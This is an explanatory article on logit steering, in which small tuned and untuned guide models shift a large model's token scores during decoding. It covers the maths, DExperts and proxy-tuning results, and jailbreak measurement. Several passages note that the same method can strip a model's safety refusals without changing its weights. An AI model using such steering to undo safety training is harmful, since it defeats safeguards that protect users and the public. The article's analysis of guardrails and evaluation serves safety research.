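# Small models that steer large language models while they generate text: attack, guardrail and audit tool

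## What is decoding, and who controls it?

A large language model takes some text and computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. Decoding is the procedure that turns those scores into writing, one piece at a time. Because scoring and decoding are separate, whoever controls the decoding can change the output without altering the model. One way to do this is logit steering, in which two much smaller models supply a correction to the large model's scores at every step, and the next piece is chosen using the corrected scores. Researchers developed the technique as a substitute for further training that takes less computation. It can also remove a model's refusals of harmful requests, add refusals to a model that lacks them, or bring out behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

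### From scores to a token

Language models work in tokens, each a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, but only the differences between logits matter.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens with logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$, the probability of token $i$ is

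$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. (Usage is a little loose. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025), for one, also calls the probabilities logits.)

As a toy example of one decoding step, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the model has just received a request that it might decline. The last column shows what happens if someone adds 3 to the logit of "Sure" and leaves the other logits unchanged.

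| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability after adding 3 to "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 4 | 0.844 | −0.17 | 0.265 |
| Sure | 2 | 0.114 | −2.17 | 0.721 |
| Well | 1 | 0.042 | −3.17 | 0.013 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. On the logarithmic scale, softmax subtracts the same constant (here 4.17) from every logit, so the differences between log-probabilities equal the differences between logits. Someone who can see log-probabilities therefore knows nearly as much as someone who can see logits. In the last column, adding 3 to one logit multiplies that token's odds relative to any other by $e^3$, about 20, which is enough to make an unlikely token the most likely one.

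The decoding program still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the toy case "Sure" would come up about once in nine draws. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, that greedy decoding can get stuck in repetition, while plain sampling picks very unlikely tokens too often and loses coherence. Most systems compromise between the two. They may divide every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the toy case, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "Sorry" from 0.844 to 0.629, and a temperature below 1 would raise it. Or they may sample only from the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k sampling), or from the smallest set whose combined probability passes some threshold (nucleus sampling).

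The program then appends the chosen token to the text, runs the model on the longer text and chooses again. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes this loop as continuing until it reaches a stop token or a length limit. Each choice becomes part of the input to all later ones, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer. An answer that begins with "Sure" is likely to continue quite differently from one that begins with "Sorry".

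### How a model comes to refuse

The logits depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides that training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model that is good at continuing text but little else. Post-training then refines the base model. One common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Another is to reward the answers that human raters prefer.

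The difference between the stages can be very large. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. On a test of whether a model continues hateful statements with more hateful text, the base version produced toxic text 70.4% of the time and the chat version 0.0%. On a test of open-ended instructions, the base version had a win rate of 2.1% and the chat version 87.3%.

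Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the weights so that, after a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal get high scores. The model can still produce a harmful answer. A provider may well add filters that inspect the model's input and output, but those are separate software.

A jailbreak is any method that makes a safety-trained model comply with requests it was trained to decline. Bengio and colleagues define the word more narrowly, as writing prompts that bypass safeguards, and most published jailbreaks do work through the prompt. The wider definition is more useful for discussing steering, because steering can leave the prompt unchanged. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also uses a wider definition, which covers attacks that alter the system's configuration, including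 its decoding scheme.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with under attack. A judge decides what counts as complying. The judge may be a person or a simple rule, but is now most often another language model.

Judges differ a good deal in what they count as a successful jailbreak. Early studies counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal phrase, so a rambling and useless answer passed (Mu 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). A later judge, HarmBench, checks whether the answer is an instance of the harmful behaviour in question. StrongReject gives refusals a zero and rates other answers for how specific and convincing they are. Mu ran six judges on the same answers, which people had already labelled. On a set of 400 answers, the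 best judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, and HarmBench 88.3%. On a second set of 330 answers, which left out plain refusals, the JailbreakBench judge matched the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks were successful according to those labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four automated judges did on average only slightly better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels, on a five-level scale from outright refusal to full compliance. One of the four was HarmBench's classifier, which seems hard to reconcile with Mu's 88.3%. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of answers. The team labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the test consists largely of hard cases and leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right.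 The result is therefore relevant to reported successes, which are also answers that some judge has flagged, but it is not an error rate for all the answers a model gives.

Errors of this kind would matter less if they were the same everywhere, since comparisons would survive. They are not the same. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot r + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - r)$$

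where $r$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. They then imagine two models that both truly comply half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the first model, but catches 90% and miscounts 30% on the second, the measured rates come out at 0.46 and 0.60. The second model looks clearly less safe, and the whole difference is judge error. Steering is open to this problem, since it may change a model's style as well as its willingness to comply, and a judge that works on ordinary answers may do worse on steered ones.

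An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries on average has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in one comparison, an attack that varied the decoding settings had 392 tries at each request, while its rival had one. The first attack scored 0.89 and the second 0.31. When they repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single try stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings, and most of the apparent gain came from counting the best of many answers. A success rate reported without the judge and the number of tries is almost impossible to interpret.

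### How far apart two models are

Steering also calls for a measure that does not depend on anybody's view of harm, namely how much one model's predictions differ from another's. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i} P(i) \, \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

For each token, the logarithm measures how much more probable $P$ makes it than $Q$ does, and the sum averages this over all tokens, weighted by $P$. The result is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is small when text generated from $P$ would also be typical of $Q$, and large when $P$ often produces tokens that $Q$ would hardly ever produce. If $Q$ gives zero probability to a token that $P$ can produce, the divergence is infinite.

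In the toy case above, adding 3 to the logit of "Sure" gives a KL divergence of about 1.01, with the new distribution as $P$ and the old one as $Q$. Adding 0.1 gives about 0.0005. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the first figure to 0.81. Researchers usually average the divergence over many steps of text, and the average can be low even when the distribution has changed completely at a few steps, perhaps the ones that determine whether the model refuses.

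### Weights and the program around them

A language model uses its weights to compute the logits, and ordinary software handles everything after that. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* treats the token sampler as a separate component. Changing the temperature, banning a word or adding a number to a logit requires no training and doesn't change the weights. Safety training does change the weights, but it affects the text only through the logits, which the decoding software can then alter.

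So it matters who runs the decoding program. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the user runs both the model and the decoding. The developer chooses the weights once, at release, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall them afterwards. They put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months.

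With a hosted service, the provider runs both the model and the decoding. The customer sends text and gets text back, and may also be able to set the temperature, raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, or see some of the scores. When Liu and colleagues steered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from outside, they could see the log-probabilities of only the top five tokens at each step. Welleck and colleagues noted in 2024 that providers were increasingly withholding such figures, partly for security. The provider can still see every score and steer its own model at any time.

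Steering needs a large model, whose output somebody wants to change, and a guide pair of two small models. The guides are identical except that the tuned guide has had extra training and the reference guide has not. Liu and colleagues call them the expert and the anti-expert. In one of their experiments, the large model was the base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and the guides were the chat and base versions with 7 billion. The decoding program subtracts the reference guide's logits from the tuned guide's, which gives a difference that reflects what the extra training changed. It then multiplies this difference by a number called the steering strength, written α, and adds the result to the large model's logits.

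How much can a pair of models that small change the output of one ten times their size, and how much does the quality of the text suffer? Who can use the technique, and for what? An attacker with downloaded weights, a provider that wants a guardrail and an auditor looking for hidden behaviour would all do much the same calculation. If the calculation is that easy, can a developer train a model to resist the technique, or can anyone at least detect its use?

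## How does adding score differences carry a behaviour from a small model to a large one?

At each step of steered decoding, the program runs the large model and both guides on the same text. Written as a formula, the steered logit of each token is

$$z_{\text{steered}} = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha \, (z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{reference}})$$

The program chooses the next token from the softmax of the results. If the small model's extra training raised a token's score, the large model's score for that token also rises, by an amount that depends on α. Where the training didn't change the small model's scores, the guides' scores cancel out and the large model's scores stay the same.

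### Adding scores multiplies probabilities

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, adding to a logit means multiplying a probability. For token $i$ the formula becomes

$$p_{\text{steered}}(i) = \frac{1}{Z} \; p_{\text{large}}(i) \left( \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(i)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

where $Z$ is the total of these products over the whole vocabulary, so that dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. (The steering formula works equally well on log-probabilities, because dividing by $Z$ removes the constant that separates them from logits.) The ratio in brackets is the factor by which training made the token more or less likely in the small model. Steering applies that factor, raised to the power α, to the large model.

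In a guardrail, for example, the large model would probably comply with a harmful request, and the tuned guide is a small model that has had safety training.

| Token | Large model | Tuned guide | Reference guide | Guides' ratio | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1/6 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Well | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

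At α = 1, the three products are 0.117, 0.800 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum, 0.967, gives the steered column. At α = 0.5, the program uses the square roots of the ratios (about 0.41, 2 and 0.71), so the shift is milder. Setting α to 0 would leave the large model's probabilities unchanged, and setting it to 2 would raise "Sorry" to about 0.99.

The steered model takes the large model's scores and adds only the change that training made to the small model's scores. Training halved the small model's probability for "Well", so steering lowers the large model's probability for that token from 0.10 to 0.05. The tuned guide also gives "Well" 0.10, so averaging it with the large model would have left the probability at 0.10.

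### Where the formula came from

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula in *DExperts* to keep a language model from writing toxic text. They described it as a "product of experts", after Geoffrey Hinton's earlier idea that the probabilities from several models are multiplied, so that an outcome needs some support from each. Their large model was GPT-2 Large, and they trained one guide on harmless online comments and the other on toxic ones. Without steering, GPT-2 had a 52% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries at a harmless prompt. Steering cut that to 12.8% with guides as big as the steered model, and to 11.8% with the smallest guides. The smallest guides reduced fluency more, however. Perplexity, which measures how badly another language model predicts the text, rose from 25 to 32 with the large guides and to 38 with the smallest.

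A year later, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a related method that uses no tuned model. It subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. All language models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off the subject, but small ones do so more often, and the subtraction penalises whatever the small model is especially prone to.

The version with one tuned and one untuned guide followed in two papers that appeared within months of each other. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, called it emulated fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues called it proxy-tuning in their 2024 paper, and used it to bring large base models most of the way to their chat versions on several tests. Unlike in DExperts, the reference guide was now simply the small model before its extra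 training. The proxy-tuning paper also points out that, at α = 1, the sum can be regrouped:

$$z_{\text{large}} + (z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{reference}}) \;=\; z_{\text{tuned}} + (z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{reference}})$$

The same output can be described as a large model receiving a small model's training (left) or as a small trained model receiving the benefit of larger pretraining through contrastive decoding (right).

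Mitchell and colleagues use the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born to show what each model contributes. The small tuned model answers with a place but can't identify the right one. The small untuned model spreads its probability over two places and a year. The ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's therefore favours places over years, but carries no useful information about which place is right. The large base model has learned the facts but may well answer with the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the correct city the most probable answer.

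### Reversing the correction

Applying the same two guides again with their roles swapped undoes the steering, because the second step subtracts from the logits what the first step added. In the guardrail example, the steered distribution is (0.12, 0.83, 0.05) and the swapped ratios are 6, 1/4 and 2. Multiplying each probability by its ratio, using unrounded figures, gives 0.724, 0.207 and 0.103. Dividing these by their total gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which is exactly the large model's original distribution.

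The same pair of guides can therefore push a model equally well in either direction. The DExperts experiments on sentiment used one guide trained on positive film reviews and one on negative, with about 4,000 reviews each. On neutral prompts, GPT-2 alone wrote positive continuations half the time. With the large guides, the share rose to 94% at a strength of 3.2 and fell to 4% at a strength of −3.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in the DExperts paper that any method for controlling toxicity "runs the risk of dual use", because the same technology could generate hateful text.

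Whoever adjusts the scores last decides the outcome. The order of the additions does not change the sum, but the last party can see the incoming scores and choose a correction that no one else can then counter. Exactly reversing an earlier adjustment requires the same guides at the same strength. It also requires access to the scores themselves, because changing the scores cannot undo a token the program has already written. Reversal fails if an earlier step set some probabilities to zero, since multiplication cannot restore those tokens.

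### A reward hidden in the ratio

Why should a ratio taken from one model do anything sensible to another? The best theoretical argument starts from the way many developers train chat models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers with high scores. Left unchecked, this can pull the model so far from ordinary language that the scores stop meaning much. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

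$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal model $\pi^{*}$ is the starting model with every answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled. Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^{*}$ gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ maximises the objective.

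Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\ln \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \ln Z(x)$$

So the log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned model is the reward divided by β, minus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term is harmless because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use this equation to train a model without a separate reward model. They also show that reward functions that differ only by such a prompt term lead to the same best model.

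In the guardrail example, the logarithms of the guides' ratios are −1.79 for "Sure", 1.39 for "Sorry" and −0.69 for "Well". If we treat each token as a complete answer and β was 0.1, the tuned guide behaves as though its training had given those answers rewards of −0.18, 0.14 and −0.07, plus a constant that is the same for every answer.

Now imagine training the large model on the same reward, but with a penalty of its own, β′. By the same result, the best large model multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta'}$. Substituting the reward recovered from the guides gives

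$$\pi_{\text{large}}^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta/\beta'}$$

This is the steering formula applied to whole answers, with α equal to β/β′. Setting α to 1 imitates training the large model under the same penalty as the small one. Setting it to 0.5 imitates a penalty twice as heavy, which keeps the large model closer to its original behaviour.

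Not every guide is trained with reinforcement learning, and many chat models have learned at least partly by imitating example answers. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the framework covers these too, because for any tuned model, the reward can be defined as its log-ratio to the untuned one, which makes the tuned model optimal by construction. This is correct, but it shows only that some reward fits, and that reward may not be one anybody intended. The log-ratio will include whatever else the small model picked up in training, such as a chatty style or a habit of hedging.

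A more practical benefit is that rewards can be added together. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7-billion-weight guide for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and mixed their log-ratios during decoding. Changing the proportions gave a smooth range of trade-offs between the two qualities without further training.

### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation concerns whole answers, but the program chooses one token at a time. The log-ratio for an answer is just the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. The rescaling is harder to convert, because the proper $Z$ is a sum over every answer the model could give, which nobody can compute. Mitchell and colleagues therefore rescale at every token instead. If the large model were identical to the reference guide and α were 1, the products would add up to exactly 1 at each step and this shortcut would introduce no error. When the models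 differ, the totals vary (0.967 in the example). An answer that passes through steps with low totals comes out more probable than the whole-answer formula would make it, and the program cannot look ahead to correct for this.

The more important gap is that steering a large model as if it had been trained requires the change that training would have made to that model, but the program has only the change it made to a small one. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second as an approximation to the first. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the approximation is good. A reward function could in principle apply to any model, but the guides supply only the change that a reward produced in one small network, after imperfect training from that network's own starting point. If a small guide fails to identify a request as dangerous,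 safety training won't have changed its response to that request. Its ratio will be close to 1 and the large model will comply, even though the same training might have taught the large model to refuse.

*RAST* (2025), which studied transferring mathematical reasoning from small models to large ones, compared the score changes that reinforcement learning produces at different model sizes. It used 50 problems from a mathematics test, with solutions written by a trained 32-billion-weight model, and measured the cosine similarity of the changes, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The more similar the changes, the more of the large model's potential gain the small pair could recover. This is consistent with the method working because the small pair's changes approximate the large model's. But the result is a correlation across a handful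 of model pairs, on mathematics, and does not show whether refusals behave the same way.

### Very small probabilities

A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and at any given step nearly all of them would make no sense as the next token. A model gives each of these a tiny probability, but training hardly constrains how tiny, because giving one in a billion when one in ten trillion would be right barely increases the loss. The ratio of two such probabilities is therefore mostly noise, and it can be enormous.

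Li and colleagues give an example from contrastive decoding. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth, where "Hawaii" and "1961" were sensible continuations, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are tiny, but the first is nearly 40,000 times the second, so "NetMessage" got the highest contrast score of any token.

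Steering is less exposed to this problem because the ratio multiplies the large model's probability rather than replacing it. Suppose two guides disagreed by that factor about a nonsense token to which the large model gives a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹. At α = 1, the product would be about 0.0001, too small to matter. At α = 2, the program squares the ratio and the product rises to about 4. The three sensible tokens in the guardrail example total only 3.2 at that strength, so the program would choose the nonsense token more than half the time. This is one reason text deteriorates at high steering strengths.

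The usual remedy is to drop improbable tokens first. Li and colleagues keep only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token. DExperts removes the large model's unlikely tokens before applying the guides' scores, so the guides can reorder the plausible tokens but can't bring back an implausible one. This protects fluency but also limits the steering, because the guides can't make the model start with "Sorry" if that token has already been removed.

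Mitchell and colleagues tried a gentler filter, which keeps unlikely tokens but stops the correction from boosting them. The mildest setting reduced factual errors per answer from 0.300 to 0.289, but the two stricter settings raised them to about 0.35. Helpfulness barely changed at any setting. The researchers describe the effect as a mild improvement, although only one of the three settings reduced errors. The experiments used a strength of 1, at which noisy ratios seldom do much damage even without a filter.

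### Scores, shared text and vocabularies

The program needs the large model's scores only for the tokens it might choose, so a partial list can be enough. When DExperts steered one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2021, the service returned the log-probabilities of the top 100 tokens, and reordering those 100 cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. By the time of the proxy-tuning paper, the service returned only the top five for GPT-3.5. It also always began a fresh reply, so the program couldn't send back a half-written answer to get the next set of scores. The paper could therefore steer GPT-3.5 only on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token.

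The three models must also share a vocabulary, or their scores won't line up. They don't have to belong to the same family, but different developers generally split text into tokens differently, so a word that is one token in one model may be three in another.

Hayase and colleagues remove this limit by working with bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three, and every model's output consists of the same 256 possible bytes. To find a model's probability for the next byte, their program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that would produce it. In the guardrail example, "Sure" and "Sorry" both begin with "S", so the large model's probability for "S" is 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90. After "S", the probability of "u" is 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The program does this for each model separately, applies the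 steering formula to the three byte distributions, picks a byte and repeats the process.

The text so far may end in the middle of a token. After the letters "hypot", a model could be partway through "hypothesis" or "hypotenuse", and the program has to consider every sequence of tokens that fits. The number of such sequences is astronomical, but the model's own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, would never produce almost all of them. The program discards those and keeps a small tree of candidates, which it updates with each new byte. The method preserves a single model's distribution over text, except for the small probability that the model gives to the discarded sequences. It works with most current open-weight models, but not with all kinds of tokenizer.

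Steering by bytes gives slightly different probabilities from steering by tokens, because it rescales them after every byte instead of after every token. The difference is trivial in the guardrail example at α = 1, where "Sure" gets 0.121 either way, "Sorry" gets 0.832 by bytes and 0.828 by tokens, and "Well" gets 0.047 by bytes and 0.052 by tokens.

Hayase and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, with 8 billion weights, using a pair of 1-billion-weight guides from OLMo 2, an Allen Institute for AI family with a different tokenizer. On a set of school mathematics problems, the large model alone scored 55.3%, the tuned guide alone 51.9%, and the steered model 76.6%. Score changes can evidently be useful even when they come from guides unrelated to the large model.

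### The cost of running the guides

A model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of weights. Two 7-billion-weight guides have 14 billion weights in total, which is 20% of the number in a 70-billion-weight model but slightly more than the number in a 13-billion-weight model. Steering should therefore make the 70-billion-weight model take 1.2 times as long and the 13-billion-weight model about 2.1 times as long.

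Liu and colleagues measured larger slowdowns, of about 1.5 and 2.4 times. Writing 512 tokens took 88 seconds instead of 56 with the 70-billion-weight model, and 42 seconds instead of 16 with the 13-billion-weight one. They attributed most of the slowdown to running the three models one after another. In a pilot that ran them side by side on three processors, steered text came out about as fast as text from an ordinary tuned model. The main drawback is then the extra hardware. At the usual two bytes per weight, the guides need about 28 gigabytes of memory.

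Steering by bytes is slower because the program queries the model once per byte rather than once per token. Hayase and colleagues report that a single unsteered model took 13.7 seconds to generate 512 bytes byte by byte, compared with 2.85 seconds with ordinary sampling.

Steered generation can be made faster because the guides often make little difference. In the proxy-tuning experiments, steering changed the large model's first choice of token at only 14% to 25% of steps, depending on the test, and most often near the start of an answer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly found that the small tuned guide alone agrees closely with the steered model on most tokens, so they let it write several tokens ahead. The other two models then check the whole block in one pass, and if the steered model would have chosen differently, the program goes back to the last point of agreement. With 7-billion-weight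 guides and a 70-billion-weight model, this speeds up steered generation by nearly 2.5 times and produces exactly the same text.

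## How far can a small guide move a large model, and when does it fail?

Researchers have mostly tested steering on harmless tasks, such as following instructions and solving mathematics problems. In the 2024 proxy-tuning paper, Liu and colleagues steered the 13- and 70-billion-weight base versions of Llama 2. In the main experiments, they used the 7-billion-weight chat and base versions as guides, at a strength of 1. They compared the results with Meta's chat models of the same sizes as the steered models, which show what direct training achieves. Llama 2 is more than three years old, so its scores are useful only for comparison with one another.

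### Instructions, arithmetic and trivia

AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. GSM consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. The model either chooses from several answers or writes its own, in which case two trained classifiers judge whether the answer is both true and informative.

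| Test | 7B tuned guide alone | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate, %) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

The last column divides the gain from steering by the gain from direct tuning. Liu and colleagues report an average of 88%, including a toxicity test where steering closed the whole gap. For the 13-billion-weight model, the average was 91%. But the average combines near-complete success at following instructions with only half the possible gain in arithmetic.

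These percentages also look good partly because the base models do badly. When asked for actors who began their careers on Broadway, the 13-billion-weight base model repeated one line until it reached its length limit. Any method that gets such a model to answer the question will raise its score a lot.

A harder test is whether the steered model beats the tuned guide, which takes far less compute to run on its own. On AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction following, the steered 70-billion-weight model scored 5.5 points higher than the guide, and tuning the large model directly would have put it 7.9 points higher. In arithmetic, the steered model scored 9 points higher than the guide, and direct tuning would have put it 28.8 points higher. Steering therefore achieved about 70% of direct tuning's gain over the guide in instruction following and 31% in arithmetic.

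A better guide helps a good deal. Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight guide on 7,473 arithmetic problems. On its own it scored 40.6%, compared with 23.0% for the chat guide. The 70-billion-weight model scored 53.9% when steered by this guide, compared with 32.0% when steered by the chat guide. Training the large model directly on the same problems gave 67.9%. The training problems mark the final answer with four hash signs, a convention that only the guide had learned, and the steered models followed it more than 99.7% of the time.

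On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a guide trained for the task scored 55.8%. The 70-billion-weight model scored 62.7% when steered and 63.1% when tuned directly. Steering probably came this close to direct tuning because the large model already had the facts and only needed to give them in the expected form.

Anyone who has the large model's weights could instead use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At 70 billion weights, LoRA beat steering on both tasks, scoring 75.3% on trivia and 63.0% on arithmetic, but its training took about 15 times as long as the small guide's. At 13 billion weights, steering beat LoRA on arithmetic, 43.9% to 32.4%, but lost on trivia.

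### Why steering beat direct tuning on truthfulness

On the open form of TruthfulQA, the steered 70-billion-parameter model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. Its answers were informative slightly less often, at 92.8% compared with 93.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining, whereas steering doesn't change the model's weights.

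The steered model may also owe part of its advantage to the guide. In their own results, the 7-billion-weight chat model, used alone, outscored the 70-billion-weight chat model by 81.3% to 79.6%. In the multiple-choice form, where the model must recognise the true statement, the directly tuned model scored 9 points higher than the steered one. If steering simply preserved knowledge better, it should have helped there too.

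The words that steering promoted most on this test often appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". A small chat model can supply this habit of challenging the question, which helps on a test full of misleading questions but might do little for truthfulness on ordinary ones.

### When the guide does better alone

In the coding experiments, the small tuned guide scored higher alone than the large model it steered in three cases out of four. The guide was a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with further training on code, especially Python. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a problem passes its tests. On CodexEval, a set of 164 Python functions, steering raised the 13-billion-weight model from 33.7% to 65.7% and the 70-billion-weight model from 62.0% to 70.7%, while the guide alone scored 68.9%. On DS-1000, which uses data-science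 questions from a programming forum, the steered 13- and 70-billion-weight models scored 42.8% and 50.6%, and the guide alone scored 53.6%.

Liu and colleagues suspect that larger general pretraining adds little to a guide that already specialises in code. But the 70-billion-weight model scored 89.2% and 67.6% on the two tests after direct training on code. Its size clearly helped with programming, but most of the benefit appeared only after training changed its own weights.

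Mitchell and colleagues tested more directly what the base model and the guides each contribute. They steered large base models with small guides, and also did the reverse, applying the change from a large model's training to a small base model. They used three model families, with models of up to 180 billion weights, and measured how much of the gap between the small and large tuned models each combination closed. A large base model with small guides closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy, but less of the gap in helpfulness. A small base model with large guides gained mainly in helpfulness.

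GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy. In a check of 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers then closely examined 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them. The accuracy scores are therefore noisy, though probably better than quick human checking would have produced.

The byte-level experiments by Hayase and colleagues show the same division on newer models, in which steering supplies the way of answering and the large model supplies the knowledge. The small OLMo 2 guides raised Llama 3.1 from 0.9% to 33.5% on AlpacaEval 2, another test of open-ended instructions, which exactly matched the tuned guide's own score. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the large model alone scored 27.8%, the guide 35.2% and the steered model 59.5%. The large model's score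 alone was close to guessing, but it evidently knew much more than that and failed to work through the questions in the required way.

Style, format and willingness to answer transfer well from a small guide to a large model because the guide can learn them fully. The large model can still supply its own facts. Steering seldom makes the large model much better at a task the guide does poorly, unless the large model already has the skill but fails to use it.

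### Steering a model stronger than both guides

The GPT-3.5 experiment tested whether weak guides could teach a stronger model something new. GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021, so Liu and colleagues used 3,531 multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. They trained the tuned guide, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on articles found by searching for each question. The program adjusted only the four answer letters, and the researchers excluded the 1.8% of questions for which none of those letters was among the five visible tokens.

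Training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. When the trained model steered GPT-3.5, the larger model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers. The gain is too large to be chance, but the guide had an advantage because it was trained on articles chosen for the test questions. Training a guide on general news would be a more realistic test. The result shows that a guide can be much weaker than the large model overall and still help, if it has learned something the large model lacks.

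### Long reasoning

Researchers have recently studied whether small guides can transfer a more demanding skill, reasoning, to large models. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, checking their steps and going back when they find a mistake. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning or on another model's written reasoning, and both methods are expensive for a large model.

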